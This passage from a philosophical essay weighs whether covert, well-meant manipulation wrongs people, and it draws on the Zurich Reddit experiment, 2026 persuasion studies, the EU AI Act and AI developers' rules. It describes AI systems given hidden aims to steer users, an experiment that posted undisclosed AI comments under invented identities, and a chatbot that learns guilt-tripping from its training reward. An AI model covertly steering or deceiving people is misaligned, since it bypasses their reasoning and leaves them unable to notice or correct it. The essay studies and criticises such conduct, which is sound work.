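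Secrecy makes domination worse, because people can't challenge interference they don't know about. It also undermines Pettit's test for freedom from domination, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The test works only if people know fairly accurately how they stand towards each other. Citizens who were secretly being steered would pass it, because they wouldn't know there was someone they ought to fear.

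Scale also affects whether people can stop the manipulation. If Vera discovers what her son has been doing, she can take the page away from him or ask her daughter for help. Sparrow points out that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. Someone who could secretly change what a whole country wants could make sure nobody wanted to overthrow him.

### A power that its holder will never abuse

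Defenders of the risk view can reply that depending on a master is bad because masters die, lose their tempers and run short of money. If the slave knew for certain that his master would never interfere, he would have nothing to fear, and it is not obvious what he would still lack.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers this reply in a discussion of imaginary computers far cleverer than people. Some writers hope to guarantee that such a computer would never want to act against humanity's interests. Sparrow answers that people would still live at its mercy, because it could do as it liked with them if it wanted to. They would escape domination only if the computer *could not* act against them, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build in such a limit and thinks it would be dangerous to try, because the computer's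 fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. He admits that the example pushes our ideas about freedom to their limits.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much, because it implies that people who value freedom should hope there is no all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good God. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Many people who value freedom hope that such a God does exist, and Luck argues that they must reject at least one of Sparrow's premises. He adds that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could maintain the kind of free state Pettit recommends.

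Sparrow also suggests that something unable to want certain things may not be a genuine agent at all. Luck answers that you probably can't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. Luck's answer seems right, and it also weakens the contrast between a ruler who could do terrible things and one who couldn't, because a person's character can rule out some acts almost as firmly as a design can.

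Luck's comparison shows that many people don't object to enormous power as such. But they may object to how someone gets it. Suppose your neighbour has a key to your house and you are certain he will never use it without asking. You have no complaint if you gave him the key, but you still have one if he secretly copied yours while watering your plants. Similarly, people who trusted a steerer completely could still object that he had given himself power over their minds without asking.

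The domination objection doesn't depend on what the steerer will do with his power, so it isn't about risk. But it doesn't show that hidden *influence* wrongs people. If domination is wrong, the neighbour with the copied key wrongs you before he opens the door, and a steerer wrongs a country before he changes anyone's mind. Domination also needn't be hidden, since an open tyrant dominates people too. So domination can explain why people might object to the God Machine's existence, but not Priya's further complaint that it changed her decision.

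The practical risks alone are serious. Sparrow observes that a government that wanted docile citizens could use any technique that reliably changes people's motives, and that making people docile is probably easier than making them good. To prevent such abuse, citizens would need strong institutions and a habit of respecting one another's rights. Sparrow suspects that a society with both could deal with its problems without changing anybody's brain.

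### A people deciding its own course

Suppose a country argues for two years about whether to close its coal mines and then votes to close them. A secret steerer had already worked out that closing them was best, and in the last week of the campaign it swayed 40,000 undecided voters, just enough to change the result. Each of them may have the same sort of complaint as Tonya. But the millions of voters it didn't influence might also be angry if they found out, because they thought the country was making the decision.

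Now suppose the steerer was ready to change those minds but didn't have to, because enough people changed their minds on their own. It influenced nobody, so the wrongs it did to individual minds add up to zero. Yet the vote could not have gone the other way, and two years of argument had no effect on whether the mines would close. If that wrongs anyone, the wrong can't be a sum of small wrongs to individual minds.

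A jury provides a simpler example. Twelve jurors listen to the evidence, argue for three days and find the defendant guilty. They never learn that the judge had already decided to announce a guilty verdict whatever they said. Nobody interfered with their thinking, and no individual juror lost the power to decide the verdict, since it belonged to the jury as a whole. Because the judge took that power away from the jury, it is natural to say that he wronged the jury.

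Someone who doubts that groups can have complaints could say instead that the judge wronged twelve people, each entitled to a twelfth of the decision. On either description, he did wrong even though the verdict was correct, and we would miss this if we looked only at what happened to each juror's thinking. He might apologise to each juror privately if he wronged only individuals, but if he wronged the jury, he should give the decision back so that the twelve can make it together. Giving the decision back seems closer to what the coal country would demand, since its citizens would probably want a new vote more than individual apologies.

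A society also can't easily consent to hidden influence in advance. Tonya could tell Irving to do whatever it took, and Sparrow thinks that people may, within limits, use drugs to bind their later selves. But if 70 per cent of a country votes for hidden influence, the other 30 per cent have not agreed to it, and neither have citizens born the following year. Sparrow notes that any programme of moral improvement would have to take a position on disputed questions, such as how much altruism matters compared with a sense of justice. Even if most people supported the programme, it would impose the majority's answers on the minority. Ordinary laws do that too, but people who dislike a law can keep arguing against it, whereas hidden influence can end their opposition by changing what they think.

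Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes in his essay *Free to Optimize* how help can stop someone from steering her own life. He imagines a very powerful AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 through your own work, so it gives you $250. If you had done nothing, it would have predicted that and given you the whole million, so you would have ended up with the same amount. If it had instead given you $1,000,000 and let you earn whatever you could on top, your work would have increased your total.

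| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times larger than the $250 top-up, but it interferes less, because every dollar you earn still adds to what you end up with. With the top-up, you end up with the same amount however much you work. The coal country was in the same position, because the steerer would have supplied as many votes as were missing, however well anyone argued.

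Yudkowsky considers the objection that it is odd to care how a helper reaches its decisions if you get the same money either way. He answers that we sometimes care only about the result, as when you are trying to cure cancer and it doesn't matter to you whether you or the AI finds the cure. But he thinks living your own life is different, and that people can want things to be true of the world as well as of their feelings. A perfect illusion of being in charge wouldn't satisfy someone who wants, in his example, "to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do".

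He also worries that people who rely on help may stop trying, as some heirs to enormous trust funds do. A helper could avoid this by keeping its help secret, but people would then have false beliefs about what their effort had achieved. He suggests improving the rules people live under and then not meddling further. The rules should be stable and simple enough to understand, as gravity is. Engineers learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying for it to spare them. A steerer who followed this advice might give the coal country a cheap source of clean power and let it vote as it liked.

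If people strongly want to run their own country, secretly running it for them frustrates that desire, even if they never find out. A welfarist can count this as a loss, just as she can count lost autonomy or dignity, but if the secret rule prevented a famine, that benefit would probably outweigh the loss.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm focuses on a different loss, arguing in his chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) that manipulation by technology threatens the meaning in people's lives. He lists things many writers associate with a meaningful life, including autonomy, achievement, understanding what is going on around you, and taking part in something good that is bigger than yourself. One of his examples is the crowd that stormed the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says many of the rioters had joined something bigger than themselves,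 but conspiracy theories and manipulation had drawn them into something bad. He contrasts them with the young people who joined Greta Thunberg's climate protests.

A benevolent steerer would produce crowds of people like Thunberg's marchers. They would be taking part in something good, which some philosophers think is most of what meaning requires. Susan Wolf, for instance, holds that life has meaning when people are passionate about projects that really have value, and the marchers could meet that condition. They would still lack some of the things on Nyholm's list. They would not understand why they were there, and if the government gave in, the achievement would be partly the steerer's. If a generation was steered into ending child labour and believed it had done so by its own efforts, it would take more pride in this than it should.

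The children would still be out of the factories. Nyholm claims only that manipulation threatens meaning, and he allows that a manipulated life can have some. So even perfect steering might take some meaning from people's lives, but a large enough benefit could make up for the loss. But the judge can't answer the jurors' complaint by showing that they are better off for having been ignored, because deciding the verdict was their job.

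### The same mistake about everyone

When one steerer influences a whole society, a single mistake can harm everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 people each have their own secret adviser, and each adviser has a 5 per cent chance of making a harmful mistake, independently of the others. On average, 50 people are harmed, and the actual number will probably be close to that. If one steerer instead makes the same decision for all 1,000, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about everybody, the average is still 50, but either nobody is harmed or all 1,000 are.

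| | 1,000 separate advisers | One steerer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number harmed | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that nobody comes to harm | Practically zero | 95 per cent |
| Chance that everyone comes to harm | Practically zero | 5 per cent |
| Usual result | Between 37 and 63 harmed, about 95 per cent of the time | Nobody harmed |

Each person runs a 5 per cent risk either way, so nobody can complain that the single steerer puts her in more danger than a separate adviser would. If only the average number of people harmed mattered, neither arrangement would be better. Someone who badly wanted nobody to suffer might even prefer the single steerer, because it usually harms no one.

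Averages don't show how well people can recover from a mistake. If 50 people in 1,000 lose their savings, the other 950 can lend them money, but if all 1,000 lose their savings, nobody in the group can help. The steerer will also probably make more than one decision. If each decision has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong about everyone, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 decisions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

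People also find mistakes by comparing themselves with others who escaped them. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Researchers discovered the danger partly by comparing those babies with others who slept on their backs. If every baby had slept face down, cot deaths would have seemed natural and unavoidable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people take a year to correct a mistake if some of their neighbours have escaped it, but ten years if nobody has. The separate advisers then cause an average of 50 × 1 = 50 years of harm in total, while the single steerer causes an average of 0.05 × 1,000 × 10 = 500.

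Open policies can also be wrong about everyone, as can separate advisers who all learned from the same bad textbook. But when a government openly changes what every school teaches, parents and researchers know when the change happened and can look for its effects. They wouldn't know to look for the effects of a hidden change. And if the steerer has altered people's values, they may not see the result as a mistake. Suppose it wrongly concludes that people are better off with fewer close friends and gradually makes everyone want fewer. Everyone may end up a little lonelier without seeing anything wrong, because no one remembers expecting more.

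A careful steerer could reduce this danger by not influencing a randomly chosen tenth of the population and comparing them with the rest. It would then discover many of its mistakes without telling anyone what it was doing. Defenders of the risk view would consider this an improvement. Citizens who object that nobody asked them would still have that objection, and they could also object to being subjects in an experiment they hadn't agreed to join.

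## Hidden influence by AI systems in experiments, law and developers' rules

Nobody has built the God Machine, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). These chatbots run on language models, computer programs that learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. It is much less clear that a chatbot knows what it is trying to do than that Irving and Vera's son did, so the first question is whether a chatbot can manipulate anyone at all.

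### Manipulation without a manipulator

Noggle, Gorin and Klenk all define manipulation partly by what the manipulator is trying to do, so a program that isn't trying to do anything can't manipulate people in their sense. Yet *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that programs may learn manipulative behaviour their designers never intended, for instance by imitating people, as developers often train them to do.

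Suppose a gym's chatbot has learned to tell members who want to cancel that they will be disappointed in themselves. Nobody at the gym wrote that line or asked for it. The chatbot learned it because it got a better score in training whenever a member stayed. Suppose too that most members who stay become fitter and are glad of it.

The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues think we can call such a program manipulative in a looser sense that doesn't require intentions. They discuss a difficulty for this idea in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, where someone causes Daniel to feel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of an old relationship. This bypasses his reasoning, but they don't think the other person has manipulated him. Anyone who defines manipulation without intentions therefore has to explain how the gym's chatbot is different. One answer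 might be that the chatbot makes members feel guilty because guilt has kept members from leaving before, whereas the other person may have caused Daniel's desire by accident.

Sven Nyholm prefers to call such influence "manipulation-like" and reserves the word "manipulation" for agents with minds like ours. A third option is to focus on the designers. On Klenk's account, they may be manipulators if they didn't care whether their program showed people any reasons.

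Whether anybody owed the gym's members different treatment matters more to them than what we call the chatbot. If your neighbour leaves his gate open and his dog gets into your garden, your neighbour may have wronged you, although the dog hasn't. You can ask him to keep the gate shut even if the dog dug up only weeds. Similarly, members can complain to the gym about its chatbot even if it has made them fitter.

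The gym could say at first it didn't know. But once its managers have read the conversations and kept the chatbot because it works, they are choosing to use guilt, much as Irving chose to use fear. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, adds that influence with a good aim, such as healthier behaviour, can still use manipulative means. The lack of human intention at the start may therefore excuse the gym for a few weeks, but it doesn't excuse a company that has studied how its program affects people.

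### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich spent about four months, from late 2024 to early 2025, testing AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If someone succeeds, the poster awards them a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

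The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some responded only to the post itself. Others also used a second program's guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts. A third kind imitated comments that had won deltas before. Some comments contained invented life stories, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

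In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison was rough because the forum's ordinary commenters had chosen which posts to answer and may have cared less about winning. The researchers later decided not to publish, so no journal reviewed the result.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The researchers said that people had to be unaware of the test for it to be realistic, and that a member of the team had checked every comment before it was posted. They accepted that they had broken the forum's rule, but thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

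Some complaints were about harm. People had shared painful experiences with a survivor who didn't exist, and some may have changed their minds because of events that never happened. Members also had reason to trust one another less, because any sympathetic stranger might be a program.

Other complaints were about risk. Someone in distress might have followed the invented counsellor's advice. The human checks made this less likely, but the researchers knew little about the people reading the comments. Other groups might also copy the method without any checks.

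The moderators also objected that people hadn't come to the forum to argue with AI or to take part in an experiment. This objection would stand even if every comment had been true and kind and had left its reader with better-supported opinions. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission replied that the project had produced important insights and that the risks were minimal. The commission's reply addressed the complaints about risk, but not the objection that members hadn't been asked.

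Members had invited strangers to change their minds, which arguably meant agreeing to be influenced, but the invitation was to people speaking for themselves, not to programs. The false life stories went well beyond that invitation, because a survivor's account of what happened to her is evidence only if it is true.

An AI comment that was honest about everything except its author would be a milder case, like the daughter's plan to have her father's friend suggest a check-up. But unlike the father, who had no rule against advice from his daughter, the forum had banned undisclosed AI. Its members had a stronger complaint than Vera in that respect, because they had refused in advance.

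The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using posts copied from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. Like Vera's son, the Zurich researchers could probably have achieved much of what they wanted without secrecy.

### What the 2026 studies measure

In later studies, researchers withheld information from people who had agreed to take part. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave informed consent, but nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a program. In another study, the consent form warned that the researchers would leave out some details until the end, so participants, like volunteers in a placebo trial, knew that they weren't being told everything.

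Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant learned about a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the instructions included using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other half, they ruled out deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation.

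The researchers distinguish process harm from outcome harm. In their view, manipulation causes process harm when it subverts someone's ability to reason and decide, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs when the manipulation succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. Process harm fits the view that manipulation is wrong in itself, although "harm" here is closer to wronging someone than to making them worse off.

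To estimate process harm, the researchers had another AI model count manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. It found them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. But the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Participants were somewhat less likely to go along with the tested model in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, though these tactics may not have been the reason.

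The model was most effective in conversations about investments and least effective in those about supplements. On supplements, the model with no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

These findings weaken the excuse that manipulation is needed to get results. They can't show that manipulation wrongs people, because the researchers assumed that subverting someone's reasoning is a harm and then counted how often the model attempted it. Their measure of outcomes is also limited: it includes people who changed their minds because the model gave them a good argument, and the researchers avoided causing any real harm.

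*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to Irving's case. In it, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States each asked a chatbot about an everyday matter such as loneliness or investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim that would harm the user, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot. The researchers gave others the same kinds of manipulative tactics but a hidden aim that would benefit the user. A third group of chatbots had no hidden aim.

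On average, participants' agreement with a relevant statement moved by 15.7 points on a 100-point scale. This figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbots had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief, which is a better sign that the hidden aims mattered. The main analysis doesn't compare how far people moved with helpful and harmful hidden aims, so it doesn't show whether covert help works as well as covert harm.

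Shen and colleagues treat whether an influence is manipulative as separate from whether it is wrong, and they think benefit to the user matters to the second question. At the end of their study, they told participants the hidden aim and asked whether it was morally wrong. This doesn't quite test the dispute about Tonya, who could admire Irving's aim of keeping her safe and still object to how he pursued it. To find out whether people object to covert help, the researchers would also need to ask whether it was wrong to hide a good aim or to use these tactics for it.

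Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. Champion debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment about giving some of a £1 bonus to charity, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI model by about 21 pence.

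The AI models seem to have outperformed the debaters by saying more. When the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, they did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

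This case is hard to classify under definitions of manipulation. The models gave people what looked like reasons, as a good persuader should, but nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Someone who gives in because of the number of claims is hardly judging how good the reasons are, even if every claim is true.

### From a conversation to a country

Persuading people in a trial is not evidence that anyone can steer a society. Participants were paid, and most policy conversations lasted about 15 minutes. Outside a trial, people can close the chat window, and they hear from rival campaigns, newspapers and friends. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influence over a large population may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how persuasive it is. Akbulut and colleagues say that their experiments only partly address the manipulation of groups or societies.

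The effects also faded. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up found no lasting effect of either on donations.

The remaining 1.9 points could matter if people had such conversations every week, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect. A shift of 1.9 points in average agreement also does not mean that 1.9 per cent of people would vote differently, because most of those who moved may have become slightly more or less sure of a view they already held. The secret steerer in the coal country needed to change 40,000 votes in a particular week, and none of these studies shows that an AI system could do that.

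Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Researchers have found similar results when telling people about a nudge. If this holds more widely, someone who uses AI to persuade people for their own good has little to gain by hiding the AI's involvement.

### A ban that depends on harm

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) applies to systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must distort the behaviour of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone "significant harm".

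The ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour even if their maker intended neither the distortion nor the harm. The gym therefore couldn't avoid the ban merely by saying that its chatbot had learned the guilt trip by itself. But if members end up fitter and no worse off in other ways, there is no significant harm and the ban doesn't apply.

The European Commission confirmed this in its February 2025 guidelines. One example is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and quit smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the Commission doesn't count this temporary discomfort as significant harm. The ban therefore doesn't cover the chatbot, even though the smokers don't know how it is influencing them.

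This rule fits the risk view about Tonya better than the other views. It covers likely harm as well as actual harm, so a company can't defend a dangerous system by pointing out that no one happened to be harmed. But an AI system would not break the rule by secretly persuading Priya to take a job she loved, or by managing a woman's moods for ten years if she never suffered significant harm.

The ban doesn't show that European lawmakers think Priya would have no complaint. Companies that break it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so there is good reason to reserve it for serious cases. The law also leaves most lies unpunished, though few people think that only harmful lies wrong anyone. Another part of the Act, which applies whether or not anyone is harmed, requires companies to design their systems so that people know they are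 dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The condition about harm has a weakness when a system talks to millions of people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that slight harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. If a chatbot covertly persuaded ten million people to spend £3 a month on something useless, together they would lose £360 million a year, but it would be hard to say that any one of them had suffered significant harm.

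### Rules without an exception for benefit

AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. Under it, Claude should not manipulate people, meaning it should not influence them with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign.

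This rule has no exception for manipulation that helps people. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid even white lies, so it couldn't tell the sister's lie about the police. Another passage bars businesses that build products with Claude from using it to manipulate users against their interests. The general rule still forbids manipulation in users' interests, though that passage, read alone, might seem to allow it.

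Vera's case is less clear. Putting careful reporting above rumour doesn't exploit any weakness, except perhaps people's habit of starting at the top. But if Claude would be uncomfortable admitting to her that it chose the order to improve her thinking, that would count against doing so secretly.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models, prohibits them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasising or leaving out particular viewpoints. The Model Spec too makes no exception for steering that benefits the user. OpenAI's stated reason is that people should be able to reach their own conclusions by their own process, which is close to what Vera would say to her son.

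The phrase about an agenda of its own is open to interpretation. A model that covertly steered a smoker towards quitting, which he badly wanted to do, might seem to have no agenda except his. Massimo Renzo would disagree, because he thinks even this kind of manipulation imposes an end on someone.

Both companies' rules fit the view that manipulation is wrong in itself better than the EU's ban does, because they restrict what a model may do to people regardless of the outcome. Anthropic's rule is especially close to the Kantian objection because it refers to rational agency, but it doesn't make manipulation an absolute wrong. The constitution lists a few things that Claude must never do, and Anthropic says that honesty is not on the list, though it comes close.

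### Why a flat ban can also suit the risk view

A company could adopt the same rules without believing that helpful manipulation wrongs anyone. Anthropic's explanation is partly about consequences. Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others, and nudging people towards its own views could affect society much more than one person doing the same.

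An exception for beneficial manipulation would also leave the model to decide when it applied. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 million conversations a week and uses the exception to covertly steer the user in one of every 10,000. That is 10,000 people a week. If the model is wrong about 5 per cent of them, it secretly pushes 500 people a week in the wrong direction. Like Leah's friends, they can't report mistakes they don't know about. Since every copy of the model has learned the same habits, the mistakes are likely to keep affecting the same kinds of people.

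A company also has to judge a model before releasing it. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testers can reliably observe a model's behavior at that stage, while its effects on people's lives come later. A tester who finds a reply that plays on someone's guilt can report that the model broke a flat ban on manipulation. If the rule allowed manipulation that benefited people, the tester would have to work out whether this person would end up better off, perhaps years later, and the company would have an interest in concluding that they would.

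The ban is harder to enforce than this suggests. Shen and colleagues tested several automatic methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and most of the methods' scores were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. A company could remove every reply that sounded manipulative and still have a model that misled people with a large number of inaccurate claims. Someone worried about risk would therefore want to measure a model's effects as well as forbid certain tactics.

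She might also share Klenk's worry that routinely relying on persuasive systems may erode people's ability to judge for themselves. Testers who looked only for mistakes would miss such an effect.

All these reasons depend on facts about AI models and their developers, and those facts could change. If testers showed that a model was almost never wrong about what people needed and that its help left their judgement intact, a developer that cared only about risk would have to consider letting it manipulate them. A developer that thought manipulation wronged people would still want the model to ask them first.
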